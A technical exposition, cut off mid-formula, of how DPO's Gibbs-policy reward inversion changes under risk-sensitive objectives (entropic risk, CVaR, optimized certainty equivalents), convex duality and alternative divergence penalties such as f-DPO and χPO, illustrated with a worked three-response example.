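# Optimal policies and implied rewards under risk-sensitive, KL-regularized preference objectives

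## Background: the DPO formula and the measurement of risk

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on average without moving it too far from the starting model. DPO replaces both stages with a single classification loss. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu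 3 all used DPO or a variant of it. He adds that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in several controlled comparisons, but that DPO remains widely used because it is much simpler to run.

The shortcut exists because the RLHF problem has an exact solution. The best policy is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, so we can work backwards from the policy to the reward. This solution depends on the objective using the average reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a model by its worst answers, because an average lets many good answers make up for a rare and very harmful one. When the objective uses something other than an average, the exponential formula may hold unchanged, hold for a modified reward, or fail, depending on what the risk is about.

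### Prompts, policies and preferences

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the text the model returns. A policy π is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and a language model is one way to represent a policy. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually one already trained on good demonstrations, and the objective penalizes the trained policy for diverging from it. When the prompt is fixed, we can omit x from the notation.

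The Bradley–Terry model links comparisons to scores. It supposes that each response has an underlying reward r(y), and that the probability of y1 beating y2 is

p(y1 ≻ y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change them, so comparison data cannot determine that constant.

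Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1, 2 and −3. C is harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, A beats C with probability σ(4) = 0.982, and B beats C with probability σ(5) = 0.993.

### From rewards to the optimal policy

The RLHF objective for this prompt is

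J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β scales the penalty for moving away, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. The example uses β = 2.

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, maximize J with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same calculation. Add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to J and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

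r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) · exp((λ − β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every response, and the constraint fixes it at 1/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the partition function. Hence

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the standard Gibbs policy. The derivation did not need to impose π(y) ≥ 0 separately, because the slope of the penalty becomes infinite as π(y) approaches zero, so every response that the reference policy can produce has positive probability. The solution is unique because J is strictly concave in π. The calculation for the three responses is as follows, with Z = 1.934.

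| Response | π_ref | r | exp(r/2) | π_ref · exp(r/2) | π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.649 | 0.824 | 0.426 | −0.319 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 0.562 | 0.681 |
| C | 0.1 | −3 | 0.223 | 0.022 | 0.012 | −4.319 |

The harmful response falls from one in ten to about one in ninety, and B overtakes A.

There is a second route that needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the same optimizer from the bare fact that a KL divergence is never negative. In the present notation the argument comes down to rewriting the objective as

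J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The maximum is therefore β log Z, here 1.319, and any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*. The reference policy scores 1.000, a shortfall of 0.319. Dymetman also traces the exponential form back before DPO, to work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) in control theory and by Ziebart (2010) in reinforcement learning, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

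The expectation matters when the objective is differentiated, because the expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is linear in π. Its derivative with respect to π(y) is therefore r(y), whatever the policy. The derivative of the full objective depends on π only through the penalty, which contributes a logarithm that can be removed by exponentiating. If the reward term were not linear, its derivative would in general depend on the whole policy. The unknown π would then appear on both sides of the equation, and the last line of the derivation would be a condition that the optimum must satisfy rather than an explicit formula for it.

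### From the optimal policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implied reward, s(y). The second is awkward, because Z is a sum over every possible response and no one can compute it for real text. But Z does not depend on y, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences. Between two responses the Z terms cancel:

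r(y1) − r(y2) = s(y1) − s(y2).

In the example s(B) − s(A) = 0.681 + 0.319 = 1, which is the true gap between B and A. Rafailov and colleagues put s into the Bradley–Terry probability, replace π* with the policy under training, and fit by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the preferred response of a pair and y_l for the other, the loss is

L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))],

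where the expectation runs over the comparison data. At the reference policy both log-ratios are zero and each comparison costs log 2 = 0.693. At the Gibbs policy, comparisons of A with B cost 0.582 on average, the lowest value possible when B wins 73.1 per cent of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They also prove that each set of rewards related in this way contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref). The implied reward therefore keeps everything about the original reward that could be learned from preference data.

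The assumption about how to average over the policy's own responses comes from the Gibbs formula, which DPO uses to convert between policy and reward. It does not appear in the loss. If we assume a different objective, the same trained policy is the solution for a different reward.

### Risk functionals

A risk functional ρ turns a distribution of rewards into one number. The expectation is the risk-neutral case. To compare risk functionals on the same example, let X be the reward for the reference policy's answer, which is 1 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.4 and −3 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 2.

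A certainty equivalent is the sure reward that is just as good as an uncertain one. The usual way to define the certainty equivalent ρ(X) of an uncertain reward X, as in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017), is to take an increasing utility function U and solve U(ρ(X)) = E[U(X)]. If U is the square root, a coin toss between rewards of 0 and 4 has expected utility 1, so its certainty equivalent is 1, half its mean. In a wider sense, any functional ρ with ρ(c) = c for every sure reward c gives a certainty equivalent, even if it can't be derived from a single utility function.

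An exponential utility gives entropic risk:

ρ(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)].

Positive θ is risk-averse and negative θ is risk-seeking. At θ = 1 the test distribution has value −0.809, far below its mean, because the term exp(3) from response C dominates the expectation. At θ = −1 the value is 1.463. For small θ the value is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance (0.889 against a mean of 0.900 at θ = 0.1), and as θ grows it tends to the worst reward, −3. Because of this concentration on the worst case, estimates from samples get worse as θ rises, according to the bounds in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a study of risk-sensitive games for preference learning. Sign conventions differ between papers. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a negative parameter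 for risk aversion, and finance papers often work with losses instead of rewards, which reverses the signs.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average reward over the worst α fraction of outcomes. For α = 0.2 the worst fifth consists of all of C's probability and an equal amount of A's, so the value is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1. At α = 1 it is the mean. A common shorthand, which Liu and colleagues also give, defines CVaR as the expected reward conditional on falling at or below the α-quantile. With only a few possible responses the shorthand can mislead: the 0.2-quantile is 1, and averaging everything at or below 1 brings in the whole of A and yields 0.333. The variational formula that they actually optimize,

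CVaR(X) = max over η of η − (1/α) E[max(η − X, 0)],

splits A correctly. At η = 1 it gives 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.

That formula is one instance of a wider class. The optimized certainty equivalent is

max over η of η + E[u(X − η)],

for a concave utility u with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero (or, where u has a kink there, with 1 among its slopes). *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) explains it as a decision about consumption: take η out of the uncertain reward at face value, and let the remainder pass through u. The idea goes back to Ben-Tal and Teboulle in 1986, according to Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. Setting u(t) = t gives the expectation and u(t) = min(t/α, 0) gives CVaR. With u(t) = (1 − exp(−θt))/θ and θ > 0, the best η is −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)], at which point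 the utility term vanishes and η itself is the entropic value. A quadratic, u(t) = t − ct², gives the mean minus c times the variance, which is 0 for the test distribution at c = 0.5. This last case comes with a defect, since a quadratic utility eventually falls. Raise B's reward from 2 to 10 and the mean–variance score drops from 0 to −7.68, although no response has become worse.

Shift invariance means that adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the risk value: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. For example, adding 5 to all three rewards moves the CVaR above from −1 to 4. Every optimized certainty equivalent has this property, because the best η shifts by the same constant. The square-root rule does not, since adding 5 to the coin toss between 0 and 4 raises its certainty equivalent from 1 to 6.85, not 6. This matters for preference learning because comparisons do not determine the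 constant in r. Without shift invariance, two rewards that fit the data equally well can therefore have different optimal policies.

Applied to the two policies so far, the functionals give these values.

| Risk functional | Rewards under π_ref | Rewards under π* |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1.000 | 1.516 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | −0.809 | 0.767 |
| Entropic, θ = −1 | 1.463 | 1.670 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −1.000 | 0.769 |

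The risk-neutral optimum already scores much better on the risk-averse measures because it makes C rare. But it is not necessarily the best policy by those measures once the penalty is included.

These functionals are not linear in the probabilities. For example, a policy that always answers B has CVaR 2, and one that always answers C has CVaR −3. A policy that picks between B and C by a fair coin has expected reward −0.5, the average of the two, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 is −3. Blier-Wong and colleagues list this aversion to random assignment among the properties of every optimized certainty equivalent. They work with losses, so the property appears as concavity in probability mixtures, but for rewards it becomes convexity, which is inconvenient in a function one wants to maximize.

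### Four places for risk

A model writes its response token by token, so a risk functional ρ can be applied in two ways. Static risk applies ρ once, to the reward of the finished response. Nested risk applies it again at every step. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) prefers nested risk because it preserves the recursive equations of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues object that nested risk is harder to interpret and can be too cautious in some problems and too risky in others. The drawback of static risk is that the best policy may have to remember its history, but a language model already conditions on all the preceding text. The Gibbs derivation fits static risk because it treats the policy as a distribution over complete responses.

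Static risk can still attach to four different random quantities.

1. The policy's responses: maximize ρ(r(y)) − β KL(π‖π_ref) with y drawn from π, so that chance lies in which response the policy produces and the penalty stays outside ρ.
2. The regularized return: maximize ρ(G(y)), where G(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that each response takes its own share of the penalty inside ρ.
3. The uncertain reward of one response: maximize E[ρ(R(y))] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where the reward R(y) is random even for a fixed response, perhaps because annotators disagree, and the average over responses remains an ordinary one.
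4. The opponents: maximize E[ρ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where chance lies in the rival response y′, which comes from an opponent distribution μ.

Liu and colleagues take the CVaR of the regularized return, following Chaudhary and colleagues' Risk-Averse RLHF (2024). For risk over opponents, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues state the risk-neutral version in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), where a response's score is its average probability of beating an opponent drawn from μ. For example, response B wins with probability 0.731 against A, 0.5 against another B and 0.993 against C, and a risk functional would weigh these three probabilities unevenly.

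Under the expectation, risk over the policy's responses and risk over the regularized return G are the same problem, because the expected value of G is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. RLHF implementations routinely fold the penalty into the reward for that reason. Under a risk functional, the two problems differ. The policy (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), for example, halves the probability of C and gives the difference to B. Its risk-neutral score is 1.213 whether the penalty is inside or outside the expectation. With CVaR at α = 0.2, its score is −0.037 with the penalty outside and 0.347 with it inside. The gap comes from C, which the policy has made rarer than it was under π_ref. C's share of the penalty is therefore negative, which raises its return from −3 to −1.61 in the lower tail that CVaR averages.

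## Convex duality between risk measures and divergence penalties

A risk-averse functional gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary expectation does. By convex duality, its value equals an expectation under a more pessimistic distribution plus a penalty for that distribution's divergence from the true one. For entropic risk, the penalty is a KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to keep the policy near π_ref. A risk-averse version of RLHF therefore contains two divergences, and the effect on the Gibbs formula depends on how they interact.

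### The dual form

Let p be the true distribution over a finite set of outcomes and q any other distribution over the same set. The dual form of a risk functional is

ρ(X) = min over q of E_q[X] + κ(q),

where the penalty κ(q) is convex and may be infinite, which rules q out. The minimizing q is the worst-case reweighting. A functional has this form exactly when it is shift-invariant, monotone and concave in the rewards. Monotone means that raising a reward never lowers the value. Concave means that if we average two sets of rewards outcome by outcome, the value is at least the average of the two original values. The theorem comes from Föllmer and Schied, and Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, state it for finite sets. They apply it to losses, so their minimum is a maximum and the functional is convex, hence the usual name "convex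 risk measure".

One direction is quick. Each expression E_q[X] + κ(q) is affine in the rewards, never falls when a reward rises, and moves by k when every reward moves by k. A minimum of such expressions is concave and keeps the other two properties. For the converse, recall that a concave function is the minimum of the affine functions lying above it. This gives the formula with q ranging over all vectors of weights, and with

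κ(q) = max over X of ρ(X) − Σ q(y) X(y).

κ(q) can be finite only if q is a probability distribution. If the weights do not sum to one, adding k to every reward changes the right-hand side by k(1 − Σ q(y)), which we can make as large as we like by choosing k, so κ(q) is infinite. If a weight is negative, raising the matching reward never lowers ρ and increases the other term without limit, so κ(q) is again infinite.

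If multiplying every reward by a positive factor also multiplies the value by that factor, the penalty κ takes only the values zero and infinity. The functional is then the worst-case expected reward over a set of distributions, and finance papers call such a functional coherent. CVaR is coherent, unlike entropic risk.

### Entropic risk and KL

Take θ > 0, let M = E_p[exp(−θX)], and define q*(y) = p(y) exp(−θX(y))/M. Expanding the logarithm shows that, for every q,

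KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) + θ E_q[X] + log M.

Dividing by θ and rearranging gives

E_q[X] + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) = −(1/θ) log M + (1/θ) KL(q‖q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only at q = q*, so the minimum of the left-hand side is the entropic value, and q* is the worst-case reweighting. Dymetman's rewriting of the RLHF objective is the same calculation with the signs reversed.

At θ = 1, the worst-case reweighting of the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.082, 0.024 and 0.894 to A, B and C. This raises the probability of the harmful response, C, from 0.1 to nearly 0.9. The expected reward under these weights is −2.552 and the KL penalty is 1.743, which sum to the entropic value of −0.809.

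We can also read the identity as a formula for the divergence. Writing h for −θX, it becomes

KL(q‖p) = max over h of E_q[h] − log E_p[exp(h)],

the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove it by a longer route, starting from a dual formula that covers every f-divergence and then choosing the best constant to add to h.

### Other pairs

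An f-divergence measures the distance between two distributions by averaging a convex function f of their density ratio w = q/p, with f(1) = 0:

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(q/p)].

The KL divergence is the case f(w) = w log w − w + 1. The terms −w + 1 average to zero, so they do not affect the divergence, but they put the minimum of f at w = 1.

To find the functional that goes with a given f, we minimize E_q[X] + D_f(q‖p) and attach a multiplier η to the condition that q sums to one. In terms of w, the quantity to minimize is

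η + E_p[w(X − η) + f(w)].

The problem is convex, so we may choose w for each outcome separately and then maximize over η. Define u(t) as the minimum of wt + f(w) over w ≥ 0. The result is

max over η of η + E_p[u(X − η)],

an optimized certainty equivalent with utility u. The worst-case ratio q/p is the slope of u at X − η, so outcomes where the utility is steep get more weight. Kuhn and colleagues give the corresponding formula for losses under smoothness conditions on f, and Chouzenoux and colleagues use it to replace a search over all distributions by a search over one number.

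| Penalty κ(q) | Utility u(t) | Risk functional | Reweighting of π_ref (A, B, C) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/θ) KL(q‖p) | (1 − exp(−θt))/θ | Entropic risk | θ = 1: 0.082, 0.024, 0.894 | −0.809 |
| Zero if q/p ≤ 1/α everywhere, otherwise infinite | min(t/α, 0) | CVaR | α = 0.2: 0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1.000 |
| (1/(4c)) E_p[(q/p − 1)²] | t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c), then constant | Mean minus c times variance, within limits | c = 0.5: 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.000 |
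| E_p[f(q/p)] | min over w ≥ 0 of wt + f(w) | Optimized certainty equivalent | Depends on f | |

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) also treats the cap on the density ratio as an f-divergence whose f is zero on the interval from 0 to 1/α and infinite beyond it. CVaR and the chi-squared penalty happen to give the same weights in the example, but the penalty on those weights is 1 under chi-squared and 0 under CVaR.

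The limits on the mean–variance row explain the defect of the plain quadratic utility. Its worst-case ratio, 1 − 2c(X − E[X]), is negative for any reward more than 1/(2c) above the mean. At c = 0.5, the formula therefore holds only if no reward exceeds the mean by more than 1, which is the condition *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives. Response B's reward exceeds the mean by exactly 1. When that reward is raised to 10, the plain formula gives B a negative weight, which is why its value fell to −7.68 earlier. The chi-squared functional in the table keeps B's weight at zero, so its value stays at 0.

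We can also limit the divergence instead of penalizing it. If q can be any distribution with KL(q‖π_ref) at most 1.743, the worst-case mean is −2.552, attained at the same q* as before. Doubling every reward doubles this worst-case mean to −5.104, but it more than quadruples the entropic value at θ = 1, from −0.809 to −3.699. According to Kuhn and colleagues, limiting total variation, the amount of probability moved, instead produces a combination of CVaR and the worst outcome. In the example, a limit of 0.4 allows all of B's probability to move to C, which gives a worst-case mean of −1.

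The dual form also explains why these functionals are convex in the probabilities, although they are concave in the rewards. D_f(q‖p) is jointly convex in q and p, and minimizing a jointly convex function over q leaves a convex function of p.

### The value of KL-regularized training

For negative θ, dividing the KL identity by θ reverses the inequality, and the minimum over q becomes a maximum with the divergence subtracted. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, write the two cases together, with one formula for the best or worst distribution. Setting θ = −1/β, p = π_ref and X = r gives

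max over π of E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

This is the optimal value of the RLHF objective, β log Z, written as a risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the reward under the reference policy. In the running example it is 1.319, compared with a mean reward of 1. It falls to 1.048 at β = 20, rises to 1.620 at β = 0.5, and approaches 2, the highest available reward, as β goes to zero.

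The objective still averages the rewards of the trained policy's responses, so this doesn't make that policy risk-seeking about them. The optimism applies to the reference policy's responses, which are valued above their mean reward because they can be reweighted, subject to a KL penalty. The Gibbs policy is the optimal reweighting.

When the cap on the density ratio replaces KL, the same reversal turns CVaR into its upper-tail counterpart. The best policy subject to π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 1/α keeps the highest-scoring α fraction of the reference policy's probability and rescales it to sum to 1. At α = 0.5, it keeps all of B's probability and a fifth of A's, which gives (0.2, 0.8, 0) after rescaling and an expected reward of 1.8. We can infer little about the rewards from such a policy, since raising B's reward from 2 to 10 leaves it unchanged.

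### Changing the penalty: f-DPO and χPO

DPO needs to recover the reward from the policy, so the capped problem is a warning that some penalties will not do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work out which ones will. They maximize

E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π_ref)

with a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one and a multiplier a(y) ≥ 0 for each condition π(y) ≥ 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives

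r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ − a(y).

The multiplier a(y) can be positive only where π(y) = 0. If f′ falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero, giving a response zero probability is never optimal, so every a(y) is zero. The implied reward is then β f′(π*/π_ref) up to the constant λ, which is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels in Bradley–Terry comparisons. The resulting method, f-DPO, is DPO with f′ in place of the logarithm. For KL, f(w) = w log w gives f′(w) = log w + 1, and the 1 also cancels. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that under these penalties, as under KL, two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy.

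The normalizing constant must shift the argument of the inverse of f′. Wang, Jiang and colleagues first write the optimal policy with a factor 1/Z outside the inverse instead, which is correct only for reverse KL, where a shift in the exponent becomes a factor. For forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), that version would give C a probability of −0.05. Their theorem uses the shift, so the mistake does not affect it.

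Solving the running example at β = 2 shows how much the penalty matters. The last two columns give the result of applying β f′ to the optimal policy. The true gaps are 1 and 4.

| Penalty | f′(w) | π*(A), π*(B), π*(C) | Implied gap, B over A | Implied gap, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), as in DPO | log w + 1 | 0.426, 0.562, 0.012 | 1 | 4 |
| Forward KL | −1/w | 0.411, 0.558, 0.031 | 1 | 4 |
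| Chi-squared, f = ½(w − 1)² | w − 1 | 0.444, 0.556, 0 | 1 | 1.778 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | w + log w | 0.483, 0.491, 0.026 | 1 | 4 |

The chi-squared penalty fails the test because its slope at zero is finite. Under this penalty, the optimal policy gives C zero probability, and any reward for C below −0.778 leads to the same policy. Total variation also fails, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences between the two KL directions pass.

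Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared divergence penalties using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Alignment accuracy was 67.19 per cent with reverse KL, the standard DPO penalty, 66.80 with Jensen–Shannon and 54.30 with forward KL. The entropy of the models' predictions rose in the same order, from 12.25 to 12.31 to 13.01. Compared with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon therefore made predictions slightly more varied and lowered accuracy by only 0.39 percentage points, while forward KL increased variety more but lowered accuracy by 12.89 points.

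Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared penalty for a different reason, which is to keep the policy away from responses that π_ref rarely produces. A reward model fitted to responses from π_ref is unreliable on these, and they argue that KL is too weak a penalty to make the policy avoid them. Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty restores the infinite slope at zero. Their method, χPO, therefore replaces DPO's log w with w + log w and clips large differences. Any positive weight on the KL term up to 1 gives the same theoretical guarantees.

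The linear term matters for responses that the policy makes more likely. If rewards span a range R, the optimal density ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under KL but only about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, up to constant factors. In the example R is 5, so at β = 0.5 these ratios are roughly 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well π_ref covers that policy, measured by the average of π/π_ref under π. For DPO the number depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. Their bound for χPO also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model.

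The pessimism that Huang and colleagues attribute to χPO concerns errors in the estimated reward. The reward term is still an average over the policy's responses, so each implied reward depends only on that response's own density ratio, apart from the shared constant. A risk functional over the policy's responses, by contrast, changes the reward term. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) proposes a method that changes DPO's loss but keeps its optimal policy, so a new loss does not necessarily mean a new objective.

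Which of these has changed matters in practice. Applying DPO's logarithm to the policy in the last row of the table gives a gap between B and A of 0.478 instead of 1, and a gap between A and C of 2.596 instead of 4.

### Regularizers as reward adversaries

Duality also gives the ordinary KL penalty a reading in terms of robustness. Put h = Δ/β in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, where Δ(y) is an amount that an imagined adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. Adding a constant to Δ does not change the expression inside the maximum, so we can choose the constant that makes the logarithmic term zero. The RLHF objective becomes

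J(π) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], subject to E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) develops this form for KL and α-divergences, using a β that is the inverse of the β here. The worst-case perturbation is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so at the optimal policy it equals the implied reward. Subtracting the implied rewards −0.319, 0.681 and −4.319 from the true rewards 1, 2 and −3 leaves 1.319 for every response. The adversary's perturbation therefore makes all responses equally good, and their common value is the certainty equivalent.

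The Gibbs policy is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1.319 under any perturbation that satisfies the constraint. But the constraint already holds with equality at Δ = 0, so an adversary who lowers one reward must raise another. The worst perturbation lowers the reward of B, the response the policy chooses most often, and raises that of C. The guarantee does not cover the case where only C's reward is lower than stated. If C's true reward is −30 and the other two are as stated, the policy's average reward is 1.205. KL regularization therefore does not replace aversion to rare, harmful responses. The guarantee also depends on the objective's exact value. As Brekelmans and colleagues point out, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform reference give the same optimal policy but different sets of covered rewards, because the two objectives differ by a constant.

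Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result. For any concave objective, the optimal policy is also optimal, without regularization, for some worst-case reward that an adversary chooses subject to a penalty. This conclusion is weak for a single prompt with a KL penalty, because the worst-case reward is 1.319 for every response and every policy is therefore optimal for it. The concavity requirement is a more serious limit here. A risk-averse functional over the policy's own responses is convex in their probabilities, and when adding the KL penalty does not make the whole objective concave, the theorem does not apply.

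### The risk-averse problem as a max–min problem

Substituting the dual form into ρ(r(y)) − β KL(π‖π_ref) gives, for a functional with an f-divergence penalty,

max over π, min over q, of E_q[r] + D_f(q‖π) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

For entropic risk the first divergence is (1/θ) KL(q‖π), and for CVaR it is the cap q ≤ π/α. Here the adversary leaves the rewards alone and reweights the responses. The policy appears in both divergences, as the distribution that q must stay near and as the distribution that must itself stay near π_ref. (If the KL penalty goes inside an entropic functional, a Rényi divergence takes its place.)

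Two published models resemble this problem but place the adversary elsewhere. In the control problem of Bhole and colleagues, one KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference, and another, with its own weight, limits an optimistic or pessimistic change to the system's transitions. The adversary responds to each action separately, so each action has its own risk-adjusted score, and the optimal policy is the Gibbs policy for those scores. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026), the adversary reweights the opponents' actions in a game, while a separate regularizer smooths the player's own strategy. For any fixed reweighting, the player's expected payoff is linear in that strategy, so the worst-case payoff is concave and the regularized problem has a single solution.

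When q reweights the policy's own responses, neither simplification applies. Take entropic risk with θ = 1 and β = 2. The worst-case reweighting of the standard Gibbs policy is (0.337, 0.164, 0.499), so response C receives half the weight although its probability is only about 1.2 per cent. The Gibbs policy has an entropic value of 0.767 and a KL penalty of 0.197, for a score of 0.570. It is no longer optimal, because the policy (0.430, 0.567, 0.003), which makes C about a quarter as likely, scores 0.975 despite a larger penalty of 0.245.

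## The optimality condition when risk is taken over the policy's responses

A risk-averse functional values extra probability on one response differently depending on what the rest of the policy does. Write ρ(π) for the risk value of the reward when π draws the response. The problem is to maximize

F(π) = ρ(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Let D(y; π) be the functional derivative of ρ(π) with respect to π(y). When ρ is the expectation, D(y; π) = r(y), but for the other functionals here it depends on π.

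### A Gibbs policy with a moving score

Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, as in the risk-neutral case, and set the derivative to zero:

D(y; π*) − β(log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for the policy gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(D(y; π*)/β) / Z.

The optimal policy π* still has the Gibbs form, and the implied reward s(y) is D(y; π*) up to a constant. As long as D stays finite, the infinite slope of the KL penalty at zero probability again keeps every probability positive. But π* now appears on both sides of the formula, which makes it a fixed-point condition. That is, π* solves an ordinary KL-regularized problem whose reward is D(y; π*), held fixed. *Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (2024) proves a similar linearization for entropy problems with constraints.

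*Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) uses such a score in robotics. Its gradient for entropic risk is an ordinary policy gradient for a transformed reward, but the transformation contains the policy's certainty equivalent, so it changes with every update.

CVaR and some other functionals have kinks, which are policies where the derivative does not exist. The risk-averse functionals in this section are all convex in π, so at a kink the slopes in some pair of opposite directions have a positive sum. The smooth KL term adds equal and opposite amounts to these slopes, which leaves their sum unchanged, and F therefore rises in at least one of the two directions. This means that no kink is an optimum, and the condition holds at every optimum.

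The theory of very wide neural networks uses the same equation for a distribution over the network's parameters. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) defines the proximal Gibbs distribution of any trial distribution as the Gibbs distribution built from the objective's functional derivative at that trial distribution. The solution is the distribution that equals its own proximal Gibbs distribution, as *Primal and Dual Analysis of Entropic Fictitious Play for Finite-sum Problems* (2023) states. If the functional is linear, every trial distribution has the solution as its proximal Gibbs distribution, according to *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (2024). DPO relies on that linear case. These papers have a single solution because they minimize a convex functional, a guarantee that doesn't extend to risk-averse training, which maximizes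 a convex functional.

### The slope of the implied reward

Suppose ρ depends only on the distribution of rewards. Then D(y; π) depends on y only through r(y), so we can write it as a function D(t) of the reward level t. To interpret the slope of D(t), we raise r(y) by a small amount h, with the policy fixed, and compute the change in ρ in two ways.

In terms of probabilities, an amount π(y) moves from reward level r(y) to r(y) + h. To first order, this changes ρ by π(y) D′(r(y)) h. In the dual form, ρ is the minimum over q of E_q[r] plus a penalty that does not involve r. A small change in r has no first-order effect through the choice of the minimizing q, so ρ changes by q*(y) h, where q* is the worst-case reweighting. Equating the two results gives

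D′(r(y)) = q*(y)/π(y).

At the optimal policy, the slope of the implied reward is therefore the worst-case density ratio. For an optimized certainty equivalent with best threshold η*, D(t) is u(t − η*) and the slope is u′(t − η*), which agrees with the dual calculation.

Shift invariance makes the weights q* sum to one, as the dual form showed. The average slope under the optimal policy is therefore also one:

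E_π*[D′(r(Y))] = 1.

Because a risk-averse functional overweights low rewards, the implied reward is steeper than the true reward at the low end and flatter at the high end, though total sensitivity is unchanged. However, the curve applies to only one policy. If the underlying rewards changed, π* would change, and so would the whole curve.

### Spectral measures

A spectral measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of the reward:

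ρ(X) = ∫ φ(p) Q(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1,

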